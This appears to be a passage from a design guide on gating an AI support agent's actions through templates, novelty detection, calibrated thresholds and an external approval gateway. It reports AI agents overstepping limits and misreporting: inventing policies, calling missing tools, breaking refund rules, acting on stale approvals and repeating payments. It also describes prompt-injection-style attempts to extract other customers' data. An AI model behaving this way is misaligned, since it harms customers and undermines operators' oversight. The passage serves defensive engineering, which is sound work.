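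A WhatsApp template has some of the same parts as the retailer's. Meta's *Template fundamentals* requires a name, a language, a category such as marketing or authentication, and an example value for each variable, which is Meta's word for a slot. Automated systems and human reviewers check the template within about a day. *Template review* lists common reasons for rejection, including threatening language, requests for full card numbers and too many variables for the length of the message. The limit on variables is worth copying because a template that is mostly blanks is close to free text.

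These rules mainly address spam and consent. Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* describes a limit on how many people a business can message outside the 24-hour window. Meta also pauses templates that draw repeated complaints or few readers, and archives those unused for 12 months. An outdated returns template that goes out every day would stay active unless customers complained about it.

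Meta's policy forbids misleading people, but its published review criteria don't include checking whether a message is true for the person who receives it. One of Meta's sample templates thanks a customer and gives her order number. A reviewer can approve that wording without knowing whether each customer will get the right number. The rules are also loosest for replies, where support bots make many of their mistakes. When Cursor's support bot invented a login policy, it was answering customers who had just written in, so the same message on WhatsApp would have needed no template.

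The retailer would therefore need its own tiers on WhatsApp. If a novel request waits in the review queue for more than 24 hours, the retailer can no longer send the reviewed reply as free text. It could instead send an approved template asking the customer to write back, and the customer's reply would reopen the 24-hour window. Since 1 October 2026, Meta has also charged for free-text replies after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number, according to its *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*.

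### Building the catalogue from past tickets

The retailer can work out which templates to write from several months of old support tickets. It should group them by what staff did, since customers describe the same problem in many ways. "Where is my stuff?" and "I think the courier has lost it" may both have ended with staff sending a tracking link. Someone then reads a sample from each large group and looks for cases where staff did something unusual. These exceptions become preconditions for the template. For example, if staff never refunded delivery on orders that customers had asked to postpone, the late-parcel template should exclude those orders.

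Past replies aren't always right, so the owner should check each draft against current policy. The retailer can then run the draft on tickets that weren't used to write it and compare the results with what staff did. Wu and colleagues similarly replay old conversations before making any update.

New gaps in the catalogue appear after launch. When the bot in Wu and colleagues' system hands a conversation to an employee, the support screen shows the prewritten replies that the software had selected as candidates. The employee marks the right one if it is there. If none fits, the case goes to the people who improve the search or maintain the replies. This gives the company a record of what its catalogue lacks, but adds a little work to each handoff.

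Coverage rises quickly at first because a few kinds of request are very common. To see how it might flatten, suppose that the retailer's requests fall into 168 types. The second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. This pattern, called Zipf's law, describes word frequencies fairly well, but it is only a rough guess for support requests. If each template handles one type completely, coverage grows like this:

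| Templates | Coverage | Average requests a day for each template added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 308 |
| 20 | 63% | 70 |
| 40 | 75% | 36 |
| 80 | 87% | 18 |

Each doubling of the catalogue adds about 12 percentage points of coverage, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many new templates as the one before. Real coverage would probably flatten sooner, because some requests never recur and others fall outside a template's conditions.

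Reviewing a request costs $2, while handling it automatically costs 40 cents in expected harm, so moving it to the automatic tier saves $1.60, or more if reviewers miss some errors. The 41st template would handle about 26 requests a day and save about $15,000 a year, while the 80th would save about $7,700. If writing, testing and maintaining a template costs more than it saves, the retailer should leave those requests to reviewers. A fixed answer about gift wrapping might be worth adding even as the 80th template, but a refund that needs a new connection to a courier's records might not.

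The saving is larger if reviewers miss errors. If they caught only half the bad drafts, each templated request would save $4.80, and many more templates would be worth writing. But the saving also depends on the new template's accuracy. At an error rate of 2.5%, a templated send causes $2 of expected harm, which is as much as a perfect review costs.

A new template can also make the existing ones less reliable, because the model is more likely to confuse similar options. Going from 40 templates to 80 would save the retailer about $1,160 a day before the cost of writing them. But if the larger catalogue raised the error rate on the original 4,500 automatic sends from 0.5% to 0.7%, the nine additional wrong sends a day would cost $720, more than half of the saving.

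## Deciding whether a request is known or novel

A model that confuses two templates still sends wording the company has approved. But it can also apply a template to a request that no template fits. To prevent this second error, the gateway has to detect novel requests, which can't always be identified from the customer's message.

### Five kinds of novelty

The request itself may be new. For example, the retailer has no template for a complaint about a leaking mug that stained a carpet. Most research on detecting novelty deals only with new requests.

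A familiar request can also contain unusual slot values. Suppose a template lets customers change the delivery address before an order leaves the warehouse. A new address across town is ordinary, but redirecting an order for 60 coffee machines to a freight depot abroad may be a sign of fraud, even though the address is valid.

Sometimes the request is familiar and only the customer's situation is new. For example, a woman cancels an order for a wedding present and mentions that the groom has died. Her request matches the cancellation template and meets all its conditions, but the template's fixed text includes a line about hoping she finds something else she likes.

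A sequence of routine actions can be novel too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. They cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, which left the traveller with no flight. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a simulated trading test in which a user asked to buy Tesla shares after the testers had removed the function for placing orders. The model called the missing function anyway. When the testers restored it a turn later, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. A gateway that checks each action separately could miss both problems.

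Finally, the volume of similar actions may be new. One refund for a cracked mug is routine, but 200 in an hour suggest a bad batch, a software fault or a trick someone posted online.

Each kind of novelty needs its own detector. Allowed ranges catch odd slot values, a log of the agent's earlier actions on an order catches odd sequences, and hourly counters catch odd volumes. Detecting an unusual situation requires a component that can interpret language. The classifiers and distance measures described below mainly detect new requests, so a high score on their benchmarks is no evidence that a system would detect a surge in refunds.

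### Novelty and risk

Novelty and risk can vary separately:

| | Little harm if wrong | Grave harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Sending a tracking link: automatic | Closing an account at the customer's request: review, or automatic only after extra proof of identity |
| **Novel** | Answering whether the packaging can go in a worm bin: review, at low priority | Offering to pay for a hand injury from a broken mug: review by a senior person, or blocked |

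A request's familiarity doesn't determine how much harm a mistake could do. A retailer that closes accounts every day could still destroy a customer's store credit and order history by closing one in error. A wrong answer to its first question about worm bins would do little harm.

A gateway that measured only novelty would approve familiar but risky actions, such as closing an account, without human review. Measuring only risk could miss cases like Cursor's, where the bot's answer about why users kept getting logged out looked harmless and the company learned of the damage only after the bot had sent it. The harm from a new kind of message is hard to judge in advance, so novel drafts are worth reviewing even when they seem trivial.

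### Exact rules

The simplest method is to compare a proposal with its template's preconditions. The rule engine in Wu and colleagues' support system works this way. Software fetches the permitted fields from the customer's record, and a rule matches only if those fields pass all of its tests. At the retailer, a failed test or missing data would make the action novel. The same record always gives the same result, and staff can see which test failed.

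A rule can give the wrong answer when the records it reads are wrong. For example, a driver who marks parcels as delivered before leaving the depot can make a late parcel look punctual. Wu and colleagues criticized systems that return a rule's answer directly, because noisy data trigger the rules too often. In their system, a language model treats a matching rule as evidence and weighs it against other possible answers. That makes sense for choosing which help article to show, but for refunds the retailer should keep the rule as a firm requirement so that the model can't override it.

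Ordinary code also has to check that the proposed action is in the catalogue, because a model given a list of permitted actions may not keep to it. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* audited 78 failures of the model in the trading test, xLAM-2-8b, on tasks where the testers had removed a function. In 92.3% of these failures, the model called the missing function.

Exact rules can't determine whether a template suits the message. The courier's record may prove that a parcel was late, but the software has to interpret the customer's message to work out whether she wants her money back or just wants to complain.

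### Classifiers with a "none of these" option

An intent is what a customer wants to do, such as track a parcel. An intent classifier is a model trained on labelled messages to assign each new message to an intent on a list. An ordinary classifier always assigns a listed intent, so it might label the stained carpet message "damaged goods". Adding a "none of these" class lets it label such messages as outside the list.

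In 2019, Larson and colleagues published CLINC150, a data set for testing whether a system can tell known requests from novel ones. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses a version with 4,500 test messages that each belong to one of 150 intents and 1,000 out-of-scope messages that belong to none. A "none of these" class is hard to train because no set of examples can cover everything else a customer might say.

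*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), by Zaera, Popa and colleagues at Telepathy Labs, whose dialogue system handles tens of thousands of interactions a day, uses two models to detect out-of-scope messages. A small, fast classifier ranks the likely intents, and a separate score measures how much the message differs from the training data. If the score is low, the system accepts the classifier's first choice. Otherwise, a larger language model is given descriptions of the top three intents and either picks one or labels the message out of scope. The researchers trained the larger model without real out-of-scope messages by pairing ordinary messages with three wrong intents each and training it to reject all three.

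The test used real messages labelled with 42 intents. When every message went to the larger model, it found 69.8% of the out-of-scope messages (its recall). Of the messages it labelled out of scope, 50.8% really were (its precision). Before the extra training, its recall was 40.3%.

At those rates, the retailer's classifier would miss about 450 of its 1,500 novel requests a day and wrongly send about 1,000 known requests to the review queue. These estimates are rough because precision depends on how common novel requests are. Still, a classifier this inaccurate couldn't control the automatic tier without exact rules to back it up.

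Catching more out-of-scope requests usually means rejecting more ordinary ones. On messages to an online gaming company's chatbot, an earlier method caught 95.0% of the out-of-scope messages but correctly identified only 41.1% of the ordinary ones. Zaera and colleagues' system caught 74.8% and correctly identified 55.7%. Their system is more balanced, but neither would be good enough for sending refunds automatically.

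Every large language model tested in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) detected out-of-scope messages better when it had fewer intents to choose from. If the retailer expands its catalogue from 40 templates to 80, it should therefore show the model only the few most likely templates for each message.

### Distance from past examples

Software can also measure how far a new message is from the messages the company already knows how to handle. It uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, do this in four steps:

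1. A small language model turns each training message into 384 numbers.
2. Software divides the messages for each intent into two clusters, because people phrase the same request differently, and finds the centre of each cluster.
3. It gives each cluster a radius *r* = *μ* + *λσ*. Here *μ* is the average distance of the cluster's messages from its centre, *σ* is the standard deviation of those distances, and *λ* is a number the designer chooses.
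4. For a new message, it divides the distance to each centre by that cluster's radius. If the smallest result is 1 or less, the message is known. Otherwise it is out of scope.

Suppose a cluster of messages about late parcels has an average distance of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. With *λ* at 0.5, its radius is 11. A message at distance 9 scores 0.82 and counts as known, while one at distance 13 scores 1.18 and goes to a person unless it is inside another cluster.

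Xu and colleagues tested the method by treating some of CLINC150's intents as known and the rest as out of scope. Its F1 score for out-of-scope detection, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 95.0 when a quarter of the intents were known, 92.0 at half and 87.1 at three quarters. The seven older methods in the comparison all scored lower. But this method and most of the others got worse as the known intents took up more of the space and new requests were closer to them. For example, a complaint that a parcel arrived two days early, while the customer was away, uses nearly the same words as a complaint about a late one. The date check in the late-parcel template would catch the difference.

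The method does less well on requests it should recognise. With three quarters of the intents known, its F1 score on those intents was 66.3, compared with 89.0 for the best older method. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small models that sort messages after the distance check, but the tight boundary may also contribute. If distances followed a normal distribution, a *λ* of 0.5 would leave about 31% of a cluster's own training messages outside the boundary. Holding back 31% of the retailer's 4,500 templated requests would nearly double its review queue.

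### Asking the model how sure it is

A company can also have the model give a confidence score with each answer and send low-scoring answers to reviewers. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of answers with a 90% score are correct.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Somebody who guesses among four options and always says 25% can expect a score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model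 of the sort that a company might choose to save money, scored 0.367.

Very small models can be almost useless for this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. Newer large models may be better calibrated than those in *ConfidenceBench*, and its questions on topics such as mental arithmetic don't resemble support requests, so the retailer should measure calibration on its own old tickets.

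*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, perhaps because a necessary tool is missing. It has to get both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Liu and colleagues also found that this ability was largely independent of how well a model completes tasks. More capable models have come out since, but the retailer can't assume that they will hold back when they should.

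Another approach is to run the same request several times, with some randomness, and see how often the model picks the same template. More agreement suggests a more reliable choice. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that sampling can improve estimates of uncertainty but requires extra runs. At five runs per request, the retailer would need 30,000 runs a day instead of 6,000. The model can also be consistently wrong. Cursor's bot gave several customers the same false explanation, which might well have passed an agreement check.

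### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to a model's scores. Instead of one answer, it produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability chosen in advance, and *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that this works with any model. The retailer could apply it as follows:

1. Staff label 1,000 past requests with the correct template or "none". The model must not have trained on these requests.
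2. For each request, software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct label. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For 95% coverage, the 951st score becomes the cutoff.
4. For a new request, it calculates the same score for every template and for "none", and puts those at or below the cutoff into the set.

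If the set contains exactly one template, the proposal can go on to the exact rules. If the set is empty or contains "none" or several templates, the proposal goes to a reviewer.

The 95% is an average over all requests, so the error rate among automatic sends can be higher than 5%. At 6,000 requests a day, about 300 sets would be missing the correct answer. If each of those sets contained a single wrong template and no other check stopped it, up to 300 of the retailer's 4,500 automatic sends, or 6.7%, could be wrong. To keep wrong sends within its assumed 0.5% limit through coverage alone, the retailer would need coverage of about 99.6%, which would make the sets larger and send more requests to review.

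The guarantee also assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together before choosing which to label. Ordinary change can break this assumption. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost of AI agents, set a cutoff using short conversations and then applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8%, above the 90% target, so the system rejected work needlessly. Coverage below the target would have let through too many errors. Adjusting the cutoff as results came in restored coverage to 90.0%. The retailer could do the same only if it kept checking a sample of its automatic sends, because otherwise it wouldn't know which were right.

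*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past examples that resemble the new ones. This improved coverage on multiple-choice exam questions when the subject changed. It helps less with a request that resembles nothing in the records, such as the first complaint about an unknown bug.

Attackers can break the assumption deliberately. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* studies models that researchers calibrated alone and then exposed to answers from other AI agents, some of them hostile. One safeguard decided whether to act or escalate. When an attack changed the model's answer, the safeguard acted on the attacker's answer 12% of the time if it pooled several models, and 71% of the time with Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model tested. A cutoff that the retailer sets using honest customers' tickets could fail similarly when a dishonest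 customer writes in.

### Requests phrased to look familiar

A customer can disguise a novel request as a known one. In their case study of a booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a customer who reserves a table for six and, supposedly as part of her dietary preferences, asks for all the allergies earlier customers have recorded. A topic classifier may pass the whole message because half of it is on topic, as with the furniture retailer's chatbot.

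Replacing the classifier with a distance measure doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can manipulate embeddings as well. Surrounding an odd request with stock phrases about late parcels might move it inside a known cluster. Splitting the message into separate requests and checking each would help with the booking example, but a language model would probably have to do the splitting, and the customer could try to fool that model too.

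It is safer for the gateway to judge the proposed action than the customer's message. Booking a table matches a template, but listing other people's allergies doesn't, however the customer words the request. Scores from a message classifier are still a useful extra check if they can only move a proposal from the automatic tier to review. An attacker who fools the classifier then still has to satisfy the exact rules.

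None of this catches a customer who lies about a cracked mug, because her request really is a known one.

### Results from two companies

The bank NatWest developed an agent that talks to customers about suspicious payments and classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a second language-model agent that watches for conversations a person should take over, such as when a customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability. Its precision and recall were both above 90% across the main handoff situations.

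The researchers tested the handoffs with prepared trigger phrases and a mixture of hostile and ordinary prompts. They also simulated about 3,000 conversations based on phone transcripts, but used those to test how well the agent classified cases. They report no handoff figures from live customers, who may reveal distress less directly than the prepared phrases do. The result is encouraging for known warning signs, and a similar agent might spot the customer whose wedding present is no longer needed. But the test doesn't measure how well the agent recognises situations nobody thought to list.

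In Wu and colleagues' test on 309 past queries, the most similar reply was often not the right one. The search software's top-ranked reply was correct only about 57% of the time, compared with about 81% after the language model chose among the software's candidates. A gateway that automatically sent the closest match would have been wrong on more than four in ten of these queries. The queries came from development data, not an independent test.

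Wu and colleagues also used 117 corrected mistakes to train the language model to choose between replying and asking a question. In 53 of these, it had picked a reply when it should have asked the customer a question, and in 26 it had asked unnecessarily. On a separate set of 200 conversations, the training raised the number handled correctly from start to finish from 173 to 181. The gain is small, and they don't claim it is statistically significant, but it suggests companies can use past errors to teach a model when not to pick a reply.

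### Setting the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and the company has to decide which scores are good enough for automatic sending. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the harm if a wrong one goes out, and *c* the catch rate. Let *r* be the cost of a review and *d* the cost of the delay. The expected costs are:

- Automatic sending: *pL*
- Review: *r* + *d* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*

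The last term is the harm from errors that reviewers miss. Automatic sending is cheaper when *pL* is less than *r* + *d* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *c*)*L* from both sides leaves *pcL* < *r* + *d*, so the company should send automatically when:

*p* < (*r* + *d*) / (*cL*)

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a similar rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and developed it further in 1970. Under his rule, the machine should leave a character unidentified when the chance of misreading it exceeds the cost of leaving it unidentified divided by the cost of misreading it. The formula above reduces to Chow's rule when reviewers catch every error (*c* = 1).

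For the retailer, *r* + *d* is $2 and *L* is $80. The limit then depends on the catch rate, as does the cost of reviewing a novel draft that has an 8% chance of being wrong:

| Catch rate | Send automatically if *p* is below | Expected cost of reviewing a novel draft | Expected cost of sending it automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | $2.00 | $6.40 |
| 60% | 4.2% | $4.56 | $6.40 |
| 13.6% | 18.4% | $7.53 | $6.40 |

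Weak reviewers raise the limit because each review still costs $2 but prevents less harm. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing a novel draft prevents only about 87 cents of expected harm. Review breaks even at a catch rate of about 31%. Below that, sending all 1,500 novel drafts unread each day is cheaper than reviewing them, but 120 would be wrong and do $9,600 of harm. The retailer would do better to improve its reviewing or have staff write those replies themselves.

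The limit also depends on how much harm an error would do. If a mistaken account closure costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the limit is about 0.17%. Account closures would then need review even if their error rate were only 0.5%, the average for templated sends. For an answer about packaging that could do at most $3 of harm, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so review would always cost more than it saves.

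To use the formula, the retailer has to turn scores into error rates. Staff can check a large sample of past proposals, group them by score and count the errors in each group. The threshold belongs at the score where a group's error rate reaches 4.2%. The average error rate for all proposals above the threshold is misleading, because thousands of easy tracking requests can hide a group of borderline refunds with a 10% error rate.

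This procedure fails for truly novel cases because nobody knows *p* or *L*. The retailer's 8% is an average over very different drafts, from harmless remarks about worm bins to invented policies. When Cursor's users first asked about the logouts, there were no past answers to estimate an error rate from, and nobody could have estimated the cost of the cancelled subscriptions. The errors also weren't independent, since several people got the same false answer. The average is even less relevant when an attacker looks for the requests the agent handles worst.

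The formula also leaves out what the company learns from a review. A review queue could have given Cursor early warning of a bug, which might have been worth far more than stopping the false emails. The retailer should therefore apply the formula only to known actions and to novel requests that recur enough for staff to measure the drafts' error rate. Any other novel request should go to a person, even if the model is confident and the question seems harmless.

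## Enforcing the tiers in software outside the model

Sending novel requests to a person protects customers only if the agent can't skip that step. The easiest approach is to add a rule such as "Never refund more than $50 without approval" to the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The model will usually comply, but nothing stops the refund if it doesn't.

### Why a prompt isn't a control

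*NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into software checks, tested an agent without such checks, built on a fairly small model (26 billion parameters). Even on a lenient reading of the policy, 36.8% of the agent's calls that changed something broke the rules. When an agent like this breaks the policy, it typically still completes the visible task, so the violation is easy to miss. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules, but customers could still try to talk it into an exception, much as Beauchamp got DPD's chatbot to swear.

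Removing dangerous tools from an agent helps only if the agent can do without them. The retailer's agent needs its refund tool, so something has to check each refund. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether it may make a particular call. The paper argues that people must set spending ceilings and lists of permitted recipients, and that the model must not be able to change them. If the model set its own limits, the hidden instruction that changed a payment could change the limit too. The paper rules out using model output to set these limits, even when a company drafts them in advance. A model could still help the retailer group old tickets, but a person should choose the $50 ceiling.

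### Separating proposals from credentials

The model should be able to propose an action but have no credentials for carrying it out. At the retailer, only the gateway holds the payment key and the password for the email account. The computer that runs the agent can't reach the payment service or the mail server. Even someone who completely fools the model can only submit proposals, which the gateway checks like any others.

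Larger companies may want one component to approve an action and another to send it. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine checks the proposed call and issues a permission token, which the gateway verifies before it forwards the call. In one test in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the model never saw the tokens, so an attacker couldn't trick it into revealing or reusing one.

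A company also has to decide who can change the rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes two levels of policy. Whoever owns the data sets limits on what any agent may do, and the team building an agent can only tighten them. For example, the retailer's finance department could set the $50 ceiling on refunds, and the support team could lower it to $40 but not raise it.

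### One proposal through the gateway

Suppose a customer complains that her parcel came three days late and asks for her $6 delivery charge back. The model proposes the late-parcel refund and gives an order number. The gateway then works through these steps:

1. It checks the format. The proposal may contain only a template name and an order number, so the gateway rejects one that also includes an amount. The model can try again, but after two failures the conversation goes to a person.
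2. It checks identity and recipient. The order must belong to the customer who has logged in, and the money must go to the original payment method. The gateway refuses a proposal about somebody else's order.
3. It finds the current version of the template and tests the conditions against the courier's record.
4. It checks the limits, including earlier refunds on the order and to the customer.
5. It assigns a tier. The refund is automatic only if every check has passed. If a condition or limit fails, the refund goes to review, unless the action is on the blocked list.
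6. It runs, queues or refuses the action. Here it pays the $6, waits for confirmation and sends the fixed text.

A free-text draft goes through the same checks on its format, recipient and links. It matches no template, so the gateway puts it in the review queue.

The gateway must never send something just because no rule forbids it. Missing data counts as a failed check, so if the courier's system is down, the late-parcel refund goes to a person. Engineers call this failing closed. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such checks, lets a policy allow, warn, deny or escalate, and also covers what happens when the policy or the evidence is unavailable.

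The facts used to enforce the tiers have to come from outside the model. *NOMOS* uses only what tools returned and what the user wrote, and ignores the model's claims. Its gate takes microseconds, so customers wouldn't notice the delay.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, combine fixed rules with a language model that assesses ambiguous cases. The rules require approval for emails to recipients outside a trusted list and escalate large payments. They haven't tested the framework in production. A second model may help spot a tactless reply, but like a novelty score, it should only be able to hold messages back.

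A mistake in a fixed rule also recurs every time the rule is applied. In simulations reported in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), correct settings let through no unsafe actions in 9,584 cases. When the researchers wrongly labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97.1% of the cases ended in an unsafe action. The retailer should have a second person check the label on every new tool.

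### The states of a queued action

Once an action is in the review queue, the gateway has to track what has happened to it:

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The action is waiting for a reviewer | Approved, edited, rejected or expired |
| Approved | A reviewer has accepted this exact action | Sent, expired, or pending again if the facts have changed |
| Edited | A reviewer has changed it | Approved if the new version passes the gateway's checks, otherwise pending |
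| Rejected | A reviewer has refused it | Nothing |
| Expired | It waited too long | Nothing; the agent or a member of staff must start again |
| Sent | The gateway has carried it out | Nothing |

An edit needs new checks because reviewers make mistakes too. For example, a reviewer might paste a link to an unapproved site or type $200 instead of $20.

Approval and sending are separate states because something can go wrong between them, even if the gap lasts less than a second. The gateway also needs a temporary internal mark for actions it has started to send. Otherwise, two copies of the gateway could pick up the same approved refund and both pay it.

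### Binding approval to the exact action

Suppose a reviewer approves a draft offering a $20 credit for a late delivery. Before the gateway sends it, the customer writes again and the model replaces the draft with one offering $200. If the approval is attached to the conversation rather than the original draft, the gateway will send the $200 offer.

The gateway should therefore calculate a fingerprint of the action when the reviewer approves it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the operation, recipient, amount and full text, and changing any of them produces a different code. The gateway calculates it again just before sending and returns the action to the queue if the codes differ. It should also fingerprint the contents of any attachment, since someone could replace the file without changing its name.

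This fault occurs in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the software then did, and in the other five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed.

### Rechecking the facts before sending

The exact text can also become wrong while it waits. A reviewer might approve a reply saying that an order hasn't left the warehouse and that the address is now correct, but the order could ship before the gateway acts.

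Asking the model to watch for such changes isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro told five models, in their prompts, to act only while an approval and its conditions still held, then changed one of those facts during the task. Without notice, four models each made unauthorized changes in 25 to 34 of 36 runs, and the fifth did so in 17 of the 22 runs it answered. A notice reduced the number to one for GPT and none for Sonnet, but only to ten for Gemma and 15 for Qwen. These failures were only partly the models' fault, because their tools couldn't reveal every change.

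The gateway should check the conditions again when it sends the action. For changes in the retailer's own database, it should make the final check and the change in a single operation, so that nothing can alter the order between them. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking shortly before the change still let through changes that had lost their authorization after the check. A refund is harder to protect because the payment service is a separate system. The retailer can lock the order record, repeat the checks, request the refund and then unlock the record.

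Two approvals can also interfere with each other, like the two refunds on the $45 lamp. If a reviewer has approved both, the gateway must check the second against the new balance after paying the first. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models grouped two changes in this way, and their toolkit carried out the second even though the first had made its approval out of date.

When the gateway rechecks an approval, it should compare only the facts that the decision depended on. If any edit to the order record cancelled an approval, a warehouse note about packaging would send a refund back to the queue and delay it unnecessarily.

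### Preventing double payments

A payment service may issue a refund and then lose its connection before confirming it. The agent can't determine whether the refund went through, so it may propose the refund again.

Xu and colleagues tested this with 282 risky actions, three families of models and four kinds of uncertain outcome. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of those where the confirmation was lost. If the retailer issues 400 refunds a day and loses the confirmation for one in 200, then at the 58% rate it would pay about one customer twice each day unless something stopped the repeat.

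The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the gateway attaches to each refund and reuses for every retry. If the payment service has already processed that code, it returns the earlier result without paying again. This works only if the payment service supports such keys, which the retailer should confirm first.

A one-time key doesn't prevent a repeat if the agent proposes the same action again and receives a new key. The gateway therefore needs a permanent record linking each approval to one action and one key. It also has to recognise the same action when its details are written differently, such as "$20" and "20.00 dollars". In Xu and colleagues' tests, rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9%. Recording and checking each action took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

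The same record prevents someone from reusing an approval. If a reviewer approves one $20 credit, the customer shouldn't get another each time she asks. In *Agenra* (2026), an approval covers one message to one recipient and is used up even if sending fails. The retailer can safely retry a refund under the same approval and key, but ordinary email has no such key. If the retailer can't tell whether an email went out, staff should check before sending it again, although a duplicate apology does much less harm than a duplicate refund.

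### Capping cumulative totals

Refunds that each pass every check can still add up to a large loss. If someone posted a trick for getting $45 refunds and 200 customers used it within an hour, the retailer would lose $9,000 even though no single refund exceeded its $50 ceiling.

If damaged-goods refunds normally total about $300 an hour, the retailer could cap automatic ones at $600 an hour. If all 200 claims arrived before any others, the gateway would pay 13 of them, worth $585, and queue the other 187. Those 187 would exceed the reviewers' normal hourly intake, but if the gateway refused claims over the cap, an attacker could use it up and stop honest customers from getting refunds.

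Besides its limits per order and per customer, the retailer needs caps for each payment card and delivery address. A thief who opens ten accounts may still use the same card for all of them. The gateway must reserve an amount before paying it and release the reservation if the payment fails. Otherwise, several refunds arriving at once could each pass the check but together exceed the cap. Reviewed refunds should count towards the totals too, and reviewers shouldn't be able to override the limit on an order.

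### Approval steps in AWS and agent toolkits

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions run without human involvement, notify actions run and an operator is notified, and approve actions wait for a person to approve them. AWS recommends writing these tiers as rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, which its AgentCore Policy service enforces at a gateway before the agent can act. It also recommends filtering out obvious violations before they reach reviewers, and using timeouts that pass a request to another reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

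The retailer still has to classify its actions and choose its limits. AWS's tiers don't depend on novelty, so the retailer would have to add a default rule requiring approval for anything without a template. Reversibility is also a poor guide for messages. A company can't recall a reply once a customer has read it, so applying the reversibility test strictly would require approval for every tracking link sent. The guidance doesn't discuss stale approvals or double payments.

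Toolkits for building agents can pause an action for human review but provide few of the other protections. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a reviewer can approve, edit or reject a tool call, or answer in place of the tool. The pause applies only to tools listed by the company deploying the agent, so a tool left off the list runs immediately. A reviewer who refuses a refund by answering in place of the tool may mislead the agent, because the model receives the answer as a successful result.

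The company can add a rule to pause only some tool calls, but LangChain's software runs the rule again after the reviewer decides. Suppose the rule pauses refunds only at night, and a reviewer rejects one the next morning, when the rule no longer applies. LangChain warns that the software will then ignore the rejection and run the tool, so the rule must give the same result both times. The software also doesn't recheck outside facts when it resumes. In a test by Santos-Grueiro, it carried out all 28 changes whose approval was no longer valid, while an added check stopped all of them.

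OpenAI's toolkit ties each approval more closely to a specific action. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, an approval covers one specific call, and Santos-Grueiro found that the software also checks a fingerprint of the call's details. But a developer can choose "always approve", which covers every later use of that tool in the same run. The sample rule for emails requires approval if the subject line contains "refund". The model writes the subject line, so an email headed "Good news" could promise a refund without review. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting checks next to the tool that causes the effect, because checks on the conversation don't cover every agent in a chain.

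### What support platforms allow without approval

Support platforms already let AI agents make substantial changes without human approval. Intercom's agent, Fin, can check an order, apply the company's return rules, calculate a partial credit and issue the refund through the payment company Stripe. Intercom lets a company set conditions on an action, such as cancelling an order only if it hasn't shipped. A company can also add a step that pauses the procedure for staff review, which Perrott describes in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*. A procedure without that step can run from start to finish on its own.

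Zendesk's customer-facing agents can likewise call other systems and update records within procedures that the company defines, according to OpenAI. Zendesk also sells auto assist, which helps human support staff. Since February 2026, administrators have been able to pre-approve some of its actions, which it then carries out without asking the employee (Zendesk, 2026). Webex offers a similar choice in its assistant for support staff. Moderated actions wait for approval, while unmoderated ones run immediately and notify the employee. On any of these platforms, the company has to decide which actions are safe enough to run without approval.

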